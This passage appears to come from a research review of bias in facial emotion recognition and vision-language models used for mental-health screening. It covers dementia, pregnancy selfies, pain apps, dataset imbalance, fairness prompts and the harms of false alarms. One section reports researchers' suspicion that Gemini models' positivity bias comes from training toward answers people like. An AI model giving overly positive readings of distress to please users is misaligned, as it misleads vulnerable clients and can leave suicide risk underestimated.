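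All seven detectors did significantly worse on the people with dementia, by 8 to 22 percentage points. The gap was larger around the mouth, eyes and nose than around the jaw and brows. The team then retrained four detectors on images from the same collection and tested them only on people whose images it had left out of the training. The table shows the percentage of images on which each detector succeeded.

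| Detector | Healthy, original | Dementia, original | Healthy, retrained | Dementia, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN-2D | 81.5% | 61.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% |
| AAM | 87.8% | 71.7% | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| CLNF | 71.9% | 63.4% | 87.8% | 75.9% |
| CFSS | 80.1% | 65.8% | 56.5% | 36.9% |

Retraining cut FAN-2D's failure rate from 38.1% to 9.8% on images of people with dementia and from 18.5% to 4.0% on the other images. The gap between the groups fell from 19.6 points to 5.8, so Asgarian and colleagues are too pessimistic about FAN-2D when they conclude that retraining can improve performance for both groups but cannot reduce the gap. However, FAN-2D had failed about twice as often on images of people with dementia, and after retraining it failed about two and a half times as often. Retraining made CFSS worse for both groups, possibly because there were too few images for its method.

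All the detectors tested on faces in profile performed poorly, both for healthy people and for people with dementia. FAN-2D succeeded on 35.2% of profile images of the healthy group and 26.2% of those of the dementia group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Poor performance on profiles matters for bedside cameras, which will often capture a face from the side.

These are errors in locating points on a face, known as landmarks, not in labelling emotion. Many VLMs process the image without landmarks, so the results do not show how well those models would perform. The findings are more relevant to systems that send blendshape scores instead of an image, because software often calculates those scores from landmarks.

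### Sad and angry labels in cognitive impairment

Jiang and colleagues applied an emotion classifier to 493 people who were looking at pictures on a tablet, such as landscapes and everyday scenes. Of these, 256 had scored 24 or less out of 30 on a standard cognition test, which the researchers counted as impairment. The classifier gave the impaired group higher average probabilities of sadness and anger and lower ones of happiness and neutral expression. The differences remained when the researchers excluded people with current symptoms of depression.

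Jiang and colleagues interpret these results as a real difference in expression, but some of the apparent sadness could come from the classifier misreading older faces. The impaired group was almost six years older on average (73.3 against 67.5), and the classifier was trained on AffectNet. In Wang's tests, classifiers trained on AffectNet often labelled older people's neutral faces sad or angry, the same pattern that Jiang and colleagues found.

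The study's attempt to screen for impairment from the face does little to rule this out. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen impaired person above a randomly chosen unimpaired one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The emotion scores reached 0.61, a richer set of facial features from inside the classifier reached 0.66, and age alone reached 0.67. Adding the facial features to age raised the AUC only to 0.68, which was not a significant improvement.

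The classifier had correctly labelled 90% of front-facing posed photographs in an earlier check, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure its accuracy on the impaired participants. They point out that labelling such faces is difficult because a person's expression may differ widely from their feelings. A care home using this kind of software to track residents' moods could not tell from the output whether a resident was sad.

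### Selfies from high-risk pregnancies

Basílio, Pereira and colleagues (2024) tested VLMs on patients in *AI-Driven Early Mental Health Screening*. They collected 147 selfies from 108 women with high-risk pregnancies at a hospital in São Paulo. Each woman completed the PHQ-4, four questions about anxiety and depression over the previous two weeks. The researchers counted a score of at least 6 out of 12 as positive, which gave 41 positive selfies and 106 negative ones.

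In one test, GPT-4o labelled each selfie "normal", "anxiety" or "depression". In another, it described the woman's emotional state, and a small classifier trained on such descriptions made the decision. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Positive cases found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answers directly | 14 of 41 | 12 of 106 | 73.5% |
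| GPT-4o describes, classifier decides | 21 of 41 | 13 of 106 | 77.6% |
| Every selfie labelled "normal" | 0 of 41 | 0 of 106 | 72.1% |

The better method missed almost half of the positive cases, and its accuracy was only 5.5 points higher than a program that never raised an alarm would achieve. Another VLM, Kosmos-2, found 35 of the 41 positive cases when Basílio and colleagues gave it a more complex classifier, but its published scores imply about 58 false alarms among the 106 negative selfies. The researchers tried seven sizes of this classifier on the same selfies, so the best result probably overstates how well it would do on new patients.

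About 12% of the errors with GPT-4o were missed cases in which the woman was smiling. In one, GPT-4o described her as happy and smiling broadly, which matched the photograph, but her PHQ-4 score was 7. She may have been hiding her distress, or she may have been happy at that moment after two difficult weeks. A better description of her smile could not settle which, because the questionnaire covers two weeks and a selfie shows only a moment. About 18% of the errors were false alarms for women with very low scores whom GPT-4o had described as neutral. One of these descriptions mentioned a weary expression and downturned lips.

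### Pain in people who cannot speak

The strongest case for software is in assessing pain in people who cannot describe it. The alternative is often a carer's judgement, and untreated pain can look like a behavioural problem. Think Global Health reports that staff at a Canadian care home used PainChek to assess a resident with behavioural difficulties and found a high level of pain. They replaced the resident's behavioural medication with pain medication, and the symptoms eased. This is one customer's story, but it illustrates what better assessment could achieve.

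Pain also has a more consistent expression than most emotions. Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, cite a review of 37 studies in which the same few movements distinguished pain from no pain. People in pain lower their brows, tighten the muscles around their eyes, wrinkle their noses or raise their upper lips, and open their mouths. Closed eyes are another sign in patients with clinical pain. These movements distinguished pain in people with and without cognitive impairment. Trained observers can code the movements by hand, but coding one minute of video takes roughly 100 minutes, which is impractical in a nursing home.

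Prkachin and Hammal describe automatic pain detection as being at an early stage and warn against promising too much. Most of the movements involve the eyes, nose and mouth. Asgarian and colleagues found a larger gap between people with and without dementia in these areas than around the jaw and brows.

PainChek's maker has tested its app on the people it is meant for. Gray, in *PainChek® secures FDA De Novo Clearance with clinical management from Donawa Lifescience*, describes a 16-week study of more than 100 people with moderate to severe dementia in five American nursing homes, with up to ten paired assessments per person. Gray's company managed the study. MedPath's *PainChek's Smartphone App Poised for FDA Submission After Positive US Clinical Study* reports that the app was compared with the Abbey Pain Scale, which a carer completes by observing the person. The study therefore tested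 whether two observational methods agreed, and neither could establish how much pain a person felt.

The app's score also includes the carer's checklist, so good agreement with the Abbey scale would not show that the facial analysis is accurate on its own.

On October 6, 2025, the FDA placed the pain-assessment app PainChek Adult in Class II, its moderate-risk category. The company had applied through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the American market. The FDA's description, reproduced in Innolitics' *SGB · Pain Assessment Software In Non-Communicative Adults*, limits the app to prescription use. The decision does not cover depression, distress or emotion in general, or a chatbot that interprets the face without a trained person present.

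### Why a demographic audit misses these errors

Audits of emotion recognition software often compare people by age, sex and ethnicity. *A Feature-level Bias Evaluation Framework for Facial Expression Recognition Models* (2025), for instance, covers these three attributes and seven expressions. If an illness is rare and about equally common in every group, it will hardly affect such a comparison. Let p be the share of people in a group who have the condition, a the software's accuracy on people without it and b its accuracy on people with it. The group's accuracy is then:

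(1 − p)a + pb

Büchner and colleagues report that software recognized happy expressions with 97.4% accuracy in people without facial palsy and 58.3% in people with it. If 1% of every ethnic group had palsy, the accuracy for each group would be 0.99 × 97.4% + 0.01 × 58.3%, or 97.0%. An audit comparing ethnic groups would show no gap, even though the software misreads about four in ten smiles by people with palsy.

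Dementia is much more common in old age, so an audit by age might reveal part of the problem. But it would combine people with and without dementia. In the landmark test, FAN-2D's original success rate for all the older adults was 71.9%, which does not show the gap of almost 20 points between the two groups.

Before using their classifier, Jiang and colleagues checked its accuracy by sex, skin tone and whether something partly covered the face, and found no significant difference between skin tones. None of these checks could show whether the classifier worked on people with cognitive impairment, the group they wanted to study.

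Some researchers do test whether disability or illness affects facial analysis. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) compared two commercial tools on 200 faces of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it, and found that the tools did worse overall on the first group. The tasks included estimating age and gender, so this is not a direct test of emotion recognition. The University of Jena's *Facial Expressions* describes research on whether facial palsy, age, weight and gender influence expression models.

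Such an audit needs images of people whose diagnoses the researchers know, and ideally a record of each person's medication and their own account of how they felt. These images are harder to obtain than photographs from the internet. For participants with dementia, Jiang and colleagues sought consent from both the participant and a representative.

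## Where the group differences come from and attempts to reduce them

Training datasets for emotion classifiers contain few photographs of children and older adults, which is one likely cause of the accuracy gaps between groups. Two other likely causes are that annotators' stereotypes can affect the labels and that a model can learn to link a group with an emotion, such as men with anger. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, adding photographs of women will not help if annotators label a woman's smile "happy" more readily than the same smile on a man.

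### Too few faces of some groups

Hosseini and colleagues examined four widely used collections of internet photographs: AffectNet, RAF-DB, ExpW and Fer2013. They used the open-source program DeepFace to estimate each person's age, sex and race. People under 16 and over 54 together made up less than 5% of every collection. Across all four, 59% of the faces were White, 13.5% Asian, 8% Black and 2% Indian. Frightened people over 54 made up 0.0% of the total after rounding, or at most about 200 of more than 400,000 faces.

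These estimates are rough, and DeepFace probably mistakes many women for men. It labelled 62% of the faces as men. AffectNet supplies about 70% of the images, and when Dominguez-Catena and colleagues applied a different program, FairFace, to AffectNet, it labelled 50.5% of the faces as women. If FairFace is right, the other three collections would have to be more than 90% men for DeepFace's figure to be correct.

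Underrepresentation in the training data seems to matter less than one might expect, at least for sex. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues trained the same kind of network on same-sized versions of AffectNet that ranged from all men to all women. Networks trained only on images of men had a recall (the share of true cases detected) that was on average just six percentage points lower for women than for men. Anger was the exception, with a gap of 24 points.

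Missing training images may matter less for sex than for age, because men and women have similar faces and make much the same expressions, while wrinkles can change a face's resting appearance more. Wang's retraining on older faces removed most of the age gap, which suggests the same.

Hosseini and colleagues' own model results seem to contradict this, since age produced smaller gaps than sex or race in their seven models. For sadness, the ViT model had an equal opportunity score of 24.9 for race, 7.1 for sex and 4.3 for age, where 0 is fair and 100 is the worst possible. But if their 22,858 validation images had the same age mix as the collections, only about 230 would show someone over 54, well below the researchers' minimum of 1,000 samples per group. The age comparison may therefore have covered mainly people between 16 and 53.

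### Labels that carry stereotypes

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, asked whether annotators label men and women differently when their faces make the same movements. They used a program called OpenFace to detect the two action units that define a standard happy expression: raised cheeks (unit 6) and raised lip corners (unit 12). By their definition, the labels are unbiased if

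P(Y = 1 | AU6, AU12, man) = P(Y = 1 | AU6, AU12, woman)

where Y = 1 means that the face has the label "happy". Comparing faces with the same movements is essential. If the women in a collection simply smile more often, they should receive more "happy" labels.

Chen and Joo compared two sets of studio photographs with three collections from the internet. The internet collections often had significant bias, especially in the labels "happy" and "angry". This fits earlier psychological studies in which observers rated women as happier than men whose smiles were equally intense.

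OpenFace's errors do not seem to explain the difference in labels between men and women. On 24,600 photographs that experts had coded by hand, OpenFace was right about raised lip corners 88.7% of the time for men and 88.5% for women. But the analysis treated each movement as either present or absent. If the women's smiles tended to be broader, some of the difference in labels would be justified.

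Biased labels can also spread. People labelled about half of AffectNet, and a network trained on their labels labelled the rest, with an average accuracy of 65%. Any stereotype in the human labels could have passed into the network's labels. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal it, because the test relies on the same kind of labels.

### Learned links between a group and an emotion

A model can learn to link men with anger even from a dataset with equal numbers of men and women. AffectNet's training images are almost evenly divided by sex, but 17,803 show angry men and only 6,962 show angry women.

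In a second experiment, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues changed the proportion of women in one expression at a time and kept the others balanced. When all the angry training faces were men, the network's recall for anger was 44 points lower for women than for men, almost twice the gap that appeared when the training images included no women at all. A network can learn that women are rarely angry if it sees thousands of happy and neutral women but no angry ones, but not if it never sees women. The gap grew roughly in proportion to the imbalance, and the researchers found no safe level of imbalance.

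Similar links may exist in the much larger collections that developers use to train image generators. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million image URLs from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images, and found 79,902 usable faces. Young adults, White people and men were overrepresented. The researchers measured links between groups and emotions with Ducher's Z, a score that is 0 for no link and 1 for the strongest possible positive link. The score was 0.42 for men and anger and 0.19 for women and happiness.

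The first score can be turned into a percentage. If m is the share of men among all faces, and anger is rarer than men, the share of men among angry faces is

m + Z(1 − m)

FairFace put the share of men at 57% to 61%. With m = 0.59, the formula gives 0.59 + 0.42 × 0.41 = 0.76, so about three in four angry faces would be men's.

This figure may be too high. The emotion labels came from a classifier that was only 66.4% accurate on AffectNet's test images. If that classifier had learned to link men with anger, it would have labeled too many men in LAION-5B as angry. The researchers checked their results with two programs for estimating sex, but both analyses used the same emotion labels. Links between race and emotion were weaker and depended on which program estimated race.

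Image generators offer another way to look for learned links. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked four Western and four Chinese generators for a portrait of a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person, or of a person with no emotion specified. They generated 1,000 faces per model for each prompt, 56,000 in all, and estimated the age, sex and race of each.

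The emotion word changed the apparent age, race and gender of the faces in the pictures. Without one, 80.3% of the faces looked between 20 and 39 years old and 7.5% between 40 and 59. With "angry", these shares were 40.4% and 53.8%. "Disgusted" raised the share of White faces from 49.0% to 81.4% and cut the share of Asian faces from 26.3% to 2.1%. The share of men rose for all four negative emotions, including sadness and fear, which people tend to associate with women. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model's bias will follow human stereotypes.

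Wei and colleagues think the generators learned these links from their training data. They cite *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) as evidence that such links can predict a substantial part of a generator's bias. But drawing a face for an emotion is the reverse of naming the emotion in a face, so the results do not show that a VLM would label more men than women sad.

### How a learned link changes a label

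Suppose a frown fits anger and concentration equally well. By Bayes' rule, the odds of anger after seeing the frown are

odds before the frown × P(frown | anger) / P(frown | concentration)

The fraction equals 1, so the frown leaves the odds unchanged. A model that has learned odds of anger of 2 to 1 for men and 1 to 2 for women therefore gives a frowning man a 67% probability of being angry and a woman with the same frown 33%.

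Reporting only the more likely label widens the difference between the groups from 34 percentage points to 100, because every man with this frown is then labeled "angry" and every woman "concentrating". A chatbot might then try to calm a man who is concentrating and fail to notice that a woman is angry.

Learned links matter most when an expression is faint or ambiguous. With a clearer expression, such as a scowl that is ten times as likely with anger as with concentration, the odds of anger become 20 to 1 for the man and 5 to 1 for the woman. These are probabilities of 95% and 83%, so both people receive the label "angry".

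AffectNet's actual counts give a less extreme example. Its training images include 40,858 neutral men and 33,708 neutral women. If a network learned the proportions of angry and neutral faces for each gender exactly, it would give a face that fitted "angry" and "neutral" equally well a 30% probability of anger if it was a man's and 17% if it was a woman's. To reach 50%, a man's face would have to fit "angry" 2.3 times as well as "neutral", and a woman's 4.8 times as well.

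### Balancing, reweighting and retraining

To break such a link, a developer has to balance the groups within each expression, not just in the collection as a whole. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues did this for sex by discarding images of whichever sex was overrepresented, which removed 61% of the images of angry men. Balancing age and race in the same way would leave very few images. The categories that Hosseini and colleagues used give 336 combinations of expression, age, sex and race, and many of them are nearly empty.

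Generated faces could fill the gaps, but a prompt that names only the emotion would bring in the generator's own associations between emotions and groups. Some groups might also be missing. When Wei and colleagues asked for a person without naming an emotion, four of the eight generators produced no young Black women. A developer would need to name the group in each prompt and check that the expressions were equally strong across groups.

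Balanced data may still leave some bias. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* that balancing can improve a group's average scores, but face recognition software makes its decisions at extreme scores, where the groups may still differ. An alarm that responds only to very high distress scores could have the same problem, although this research did not cover emotion.

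Reweighting keeps all the images but makes mistakes on scarce groups count more during training. Gaya-Morey and colleagues reweighted AffectNet by age, using estimates from a program typically off by about five years. They also tried training the network to predict age alongside expression, and giving it the estimated age as an input. They report consistent gains in accuracy on older faces, especially for the expressions the original networks most often got wrong.

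The only older faces in the tests were posed studio photographs from FACES, with 114 for each expression, so the gains may be smaller for spontaneous expressions in a care home. Reweighting can also magnify labelling errors. If annotators mistook wrinkled resting faces for sad ones, giving those images more weight would make the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

To deal with biased labels, Chen and Joo changed what the network learns. Their method adds a penalty, called a triplet loss, that compares three faces at a time. In its usual form, the loss is

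max(0, d(a, s) − d(a, u) + margin)

Here a is any face, s is a face with similar action units, and u is a face with different action units. d is the distance between two faces in the network's internal representation. The penalty is zero when s is closer to a than u is by at least the margin. This encourages the network to treat the same smile alike on a man and a woman, even if annotators labeled them differently.

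Chen and Joo report that this method removed more of the label bias than existing methods, which could not fully remove it. However, it depends on detecting action units accurately, which may be harder for people with dementia because landmark detectors make more errors on their faces.

### Fairness instructions in the prompt

A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's VLM usually can't change the training data, but it can change the prompt. *FAIR_XAI* (Chiang, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps with two small VLMs, Qwen2-VL-2B and Phi-3.5-Vision. The models had to decide whether a person was depressed, a broader task than labelling an expression. They received text rather than pictures. The prompt listed selected measurements of the person's facial movements and voice, taken by other software, along with details such as gender.

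The fairness version of the prompt told the model to reason step by step, use only the clinical measurements, ignore gender and race, apply the same standard to everyone and correct any assumptions it noticed. The prompt still stated the person's gender, and Chiang and colleagues did not compare these instructions with leaving the gender out. They also added the reasoning step and the fairness rules together, so the results cannot show which made a difference.

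One of the two datasets consists of 44 sessions in which 11 people talked to a wellbeing coach. The labels came from the participants' own mood ratings. The table reports equal opportunity gaps, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the sessions in the published counts, at most 41 of the 44.

| | Qwen2-VL, original prompt | Qwen2-VL, fairness prompt | Phi-3.5, original prompt | Phi-3.5, fairness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
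| "Depressed" sessions detected | 23 of 24 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| False alarms | 16 of 17 | 1 of 14 | 12 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Accuracy | 58.5% | 52.9% | 56.1% | 51.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.020 | 0.155 | 0.047 | −0.041 |
| Racial gap | 0.056 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| Gender gap | 0.071 | 0.417 | 0.086 | 0.229 |

The fairness prompt removed Phi's racial gap, but the model's agreement with the participants' ratings fell slightly below chance, and its gender gap widened. Qwen originally labeled almost every session depressed. With the fairness prompt, its kappa improved, but it missed three-quarters of the depressed sessions and both its gaps grew sharply. Because there were only 11 participants, one or two of them could account for much of any change. Chiang and colleagues describe the group differences in this dataset as indicative rather than precise.

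The other dataset, E-DAIC, contains 275 interviews. The published results cover 56 people, of whom 17 counted as depressed according to a questionnaire. With the fairness prompt, Phi detected 14 of the 17 instead of 10, but its false alarms rose from 4 to 15. Its gender gap changed little, from 0.069 to 0.097. Qwen's equal opportunity gap was already zero with the original prompt, because Qwen classified 54 of the 56 people as depressed, including all 17 who were. The study's summary nevertheless attributes Qwen's perfect equal opportunity on this dataset to fairness prompting.

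### What happened when face data was added

In a separate experiment on E-DAIC, Chiang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect depression from different combinations of signals. The VLM processed only the interview transcript, while separate small networks processed the face and voice measurements. E-DAIC does not record race, so the gaps below are between men and women.

| Signals | Qwen2-VL accuracy | Qwen2-VL gap | Phi-3.5 accuracy | Phi-3.5 gap |
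|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 67.9% | 0.153 | 71.4% | 0.250 |
| Text and face | 57.1% | 0.418 | 66.1% | 0.224 |
| Text and voice | 30.4% | 0.059 | 57.1% | 0.388 |
| Text, face and voice | 60.7% | 0.306 | 62.5% | 0.106 |

Adding face data to the text raised Qwen's gap from 0.153 to 0.418 and made the model less accurate, but it slightly reduced Phi's gap. Chiang and colleagues suggest that extra signals dilute the bias in the text. Phi's result with all three signals fits this explanation, but Qwen's gap doubled with all three.

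The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. If the 17 depressed people were divided about evenly by sex, the whole increase in Qwen's gap could come from it classifying two or three of them differently. Accuracy was also poor. Calling everyone "not depressed" would have been right 69.6% of the time, and only Phi, when given only text, did better.

### Why equal error rates can be worthless

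Chiang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias during training by penalising the classifier for relying on features closely tied to a person's gender. Both models then classified everyone as "not depressed". The gender gap was zero because they detected none of the depressed men or women. Classifying everyone as depressed would also give a gap of zero, because the models would detect all of the depressed men and women.

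The same is true of any software that ignores the client. If it raises alarms at random with probability q, it will detect a share q of the distressed clients in every group and raise false alarms for a share q of the others. This satisfies both equal opportunity and the stricter standard of equalized odds, but kappa is zero because the alarms carry no information.

If two groups each have 20 distressed clients, a program that detects none of them has no gap in detection rates. A program that detects 18 in the first group and 16 in the second has a gap of 10 percentage points, but it is better for both groups, provided it does not raise too many false alarms. Chiang and colleagues recommend reporting kappa alongside fairness measures and rejecting any remedy that makes a model fairer only because its predictions have collapsed.

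### Comparing clients with themselves

Software could also compare a client's expression with their resting face, known as a personal baseline. Suppose a program scores how far the corners of the mouth turn down, from 0 to 10, and treats a score of 4 as sad. If an older man's mouth scores 4 at rest, the program would label his resting face as sad. Subtracting his baseline would bring his resting score to 0, so the program could respond to changes in his expression instead.

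None of the remedies proposed by Gaya-Morey and colleagues, Chen and Joo, or Chiang and colleagues uses such a baseline. The closest evidence comes from Wang's tests, where one classifier measured movement from a neutral photograph of the same person. Its age gap was smaller than those of the five ordinary classifiers, but its task was easier because it did not have to label neutral faces.

A baseline would be of little help for a client with Parkinson's disease whose face barely moves, because the program would have almost no change to measure. A baseline recorded when a client was already depressed could even hide distress. The program would treat her flat expression as normal and might detect a difference only when she began to recover.

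## What happens when distress is misread

A chatbot that misses a client's distress may reply cheerfully, fail to refer her to a human counsellor and leave her feeling unheard. A false alarm can bring a crisis team or the police to someone who doesn't need them, leave a wrong note in her record or make her doubt her own feelings. Researchers have tested several steps that could lead to such harm, including whether clinicians follow wrong advice from software, but most of these tests didn't use faces. None of the studies documents a real client harmed because software misread a face, but they didn't look for such incidents, so they can't show that the harm is rare.

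### What a gap in detection costs

Suppose software screens 1,000 clients in each of two groups. In each group, 100 clients are in acute distress, and the software correctly clears 90% of the other 900. It detects 80% of the distressed clients in group A but only 60% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed clients detected | 80 | 60 |
| Distressed clients missed | 20 | 40 |
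| False alarms | 90 | 90 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 87% |

The software misses twice as many distressed clients in group B, although its accuracy is only two percentage points lower. Its alarms are also correct less often in group B. A counsellor who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to take that group's alarms less seriously, which would widen the gap. The developer could lower the alarm threshold for group B until the software detected 80% of distressed clients there too, but this would probably add to the 90 false alarms.

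The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common distress is. If d is the share of clients in distress, s the share of them that the software detects and f the false alarm rate, it is:

sd / (sd + f(1 − d))

If only 10 of the 1,000 clients in group A were in acute distress, the software would raise 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

A chatbot may also screen the same person at every session. If each session carried an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, 65% of clients who were fine throughout would get at least one in ten sessions (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But mistakes caused by how a person's face looks tend to recur. An older man whose resting face is misclassified as sad could get a false alarm nearly every time, while a client who habitually masks her distress could go unnoticed for months.

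### Do models favour positive emotions?

Models would be more likely to miss distress if they recognised positive emotions better than negative ones. Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Gemini models in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, which tested gestures and voices rather than faces. The videos showed actors from the neck down, and the recordings contained meaningless sentences spoken with emotion. The researchers tested three models in February and March 2025 and compared their answers with people's answers from earlier studies.

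| Input and emotions | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2 Flash | Gemini 2 Pro (experimental) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures, positive | 76.0% | 64.3% | 79.6% | 85.4% |
| Gestures, negative | 77.0% | 53.3% | 50.8% | 58.8% |
| Voice, positive | 44.9% | 35.7% | 56.8% | 52.9% |
| Voice, negative | 45.7% | 38.5% | 42.7% | 43.9% |

Piterman and colleagues call this a positivity bias. Many errors still replaced one negative emotion with another, so the term does not mean that the models usually mistook distress for happiness. The models often labelled sad gestures "disgusted" and frightened ones "ashamed". An alarm that responded to any negative emotion would still go off in these cases, though the chatbot might then say the wrong thing.

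The result also rests on few examples, since the gesture test had 14 positive and 20 negative clips. Each model labelled each clip 20 times, and the significance tests treated these repeated answers as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It is also unclear whether the pattern extends to faces. In Schmidmaier and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini had nearly the opposite problem, often labelling neutral faces sad.

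Piterman and colleagues suspect that training models to give answers people like is the main cause, but they did not compare models before and after such training. They warn of underestimated suicide risk and inappropriately optimistic replies, which they expect but did not observe.

There is a little evidence on how people react to an overly positive reading of their emotions. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) studied people whose smartwatch data contradicted their feelings. Some felt better after seeing more positive data, but a few felt that it invalidated their negative emotions. The sample was small, and the findings may not apply to counselling, where a client who has just described a loss might mind a cheerful reply more.

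### When the face and the words disagree

A chatbot that receives both a client's face and her words has to handle conflicts between the two. For *E-THER*, Tahir, Johnson and colleagues (2025) recorded 18 people in sessions with a clinical psychologist. Raters compared what each client said with a video frame from the same moment and marked a mismatch in 161 of 789 exchanges (20.4%). Some clients looked more distressed than they admitted, and others looked happy while discussing something sad. A psychologist checked 100 exchanges and agreed with the raters in 92 about whether there was a mismatch.

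Tahir and colleagues trained three small VLMs on 16 of the sessions, making errors on mismatched exchanges count up to twice as much. Each exchange had the weight

w = 1 + s^γ

where s is the size of the mismatch, from 0 to 1, and γ is a number close to 1. The researchers also trained versions of two of the models without pictures. For one of these models, VideoLLaVA, leaving out the pictures lowered a score for adherence to person-centred therapy, a non-directive style of counselling, from 0.635 to 0.580. Its three other scores fell by 5% or less, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

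These scores are weak evidence that the pictures helped the model understand clients. Software calculated them partly by looking for phrases such as "you feel" and "that makes sense", and they cover only 60 exchanges from two sessions. In one exchange, a client said they thought they had hit birds but not people. The fully trained model's reply implied that the client had hit people as well. That reply still scored 0.477 for responsive engagement, while the reply from a version trained without the extra weight on mismatches scored 0.246. Tahir and colleagues do not claim that their models are clinically effective.

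Even a correctly detected mismatch does not prove that a client is hiding something. Wang and Zhou (2026) point out in *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* that mixed emotions, personal style and context can also cause one, and that people can sometimes conceal a feeling without any obvious conflict. They propose training a model on recordings with separate labels for the emotion a person showed, the emotion the person felt and whether the person was concealing it. The last two labels would rely on evidence such as participants' own reports. They would also edit some recordings, for example by making a sad face neutral, but only to test how the model handles conflicting signals, because an edited face doesn't show that anyone hid a feeling. The proposal has no results yet.

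Existing models may handle such conflicts by neglecting one of the signals. Wang and Zhou describe a benchmark called EmoMM, whose developers found that models made too little use of video. A similar weakness appears when voice and words disagree. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) scored the words and the voice in each recording for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a person seems), then measured the distance between the two sets of scores. When models received the audio, a larger distance raised the odds of a wrong emotion label in all three collections of recordings, which included acted and spontaneous speech. If the same is true of faces, a camera may help least with clients whose expressions contradict their words, even though they are supposed to benefit most.

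### False alarms that lead to the police or a wrong record

The closest evidence on unwanted escalation comes from an experiment on mental health emergencies. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to choose between medical help and the police, some with advice from a biased AI system. The conference version, *Just Following AI Orders*, reports that decisions were unbiased without advice. When the biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men.

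When the system gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions. A counselling tool that displays "possible distress" might therefore do less harm than one that displays "call emergency services". This was an online experiment, though, and the advice did not come from reading faces. It shows how a biased false alarm could send the police to a client, but it does not document a case where this happened.

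A wrong label can also outlast the session. MorphCast's telehealth tool lets therapists export a report of a patient's emotional shifts. A colleague who later reads "angry" in that report may have no recording to check it against. *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* tested whether displaying an emotion estimate changes how viewers see someone in a video. Viewers' impressions shifted towards the estimate, but the shift was small and not statistically significant. It is unknown whether a label in a clinical record would influence a therapist more strongly.

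### People whom software tells what they feel

Some people trust software over their own feelings. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), researchers gave 64 people feedback from a sensor that measures electrical changes in the skin, a sign of arousal. They presented the readings as a sign of being "alert and engaged" or "stressed", or without interpretation. The interpretation significantly influenced how people judged their own emotions. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about them. A client who feels low might likewise doubt herself if a chatbot told her she looked happy.

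Feedback about an emotion can also change it. The review *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* found that feedback implying strong bodily arousal, such as the sound of a fast heartbeat, tended to intensify whatever emotion a person was feeling. Telling a slightly anxious client that she looks very agitated could therefore make her more anxious, although these studies tested feedback about the body rather than the face.

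*Could Having Access to Real-Time Data on Your Emotions Influence Subsequent Behavior?* (Kadoya, Fukuda and Khan, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 30 employees of a Japanese insurance company. All of them wore wristbands that inferred their emotions from their heartbeat over ten working days, but only some could see the results. The wristbands recorded fewer happy states and more angry and sad ones among those who could. Because the wristbands both supplied the feedback and measured the outcome, the trial does not show that these employees felt worse. The wristbands also labelled employees angry 36% of the time, more than any other state, which is a reason to doubt the labels.

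*FaceValue* (2026) gave people live feedback on their own facial expressions during remote meetings. Several participants found the extra monitoring tiring, though many found the self-awareness useful. One said the labels seemed random, and another said the system tended to flag thinking as negative emotion. A counselling client who pauses to think about a painful question could get the same false label.

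People also reject feedback that seems wrong. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), a study of social media conversations, 58% of those who received feedback on their own emotions appreciated it, but seven complained it was inaccurate. The system reported negative emotions when people discussed negative topics, even if they did not mean to express any. The smartwatch users in *The Data-Expectation Gap* trusted their own judgment when they were certain of their feelings, but readings that showed them feeling worse than they did sometimes worried them. Clients who seek counselling because they can't make sense of their feelings may find it harder to dismiss a wrong label.

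A mismatch could also be useful. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) cite a finding that people became more self-aware when their observed expressions differed from what they felt. This is another reason for a chatbot to ask about a mismatch instead of telling the client which emotion is real.

### Clinicians who defer to the software

A therapist could catch the software's errors, but people tend to rely too much on automated advice, a problem known as automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice despite contrary evidence from failing to act because the software raised no alert. In counselling, a therapist might record anger because a dashboard shows it, or overlook a client's hopelessness because the dashboard shows nothing.

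The effect can be large in other medical tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

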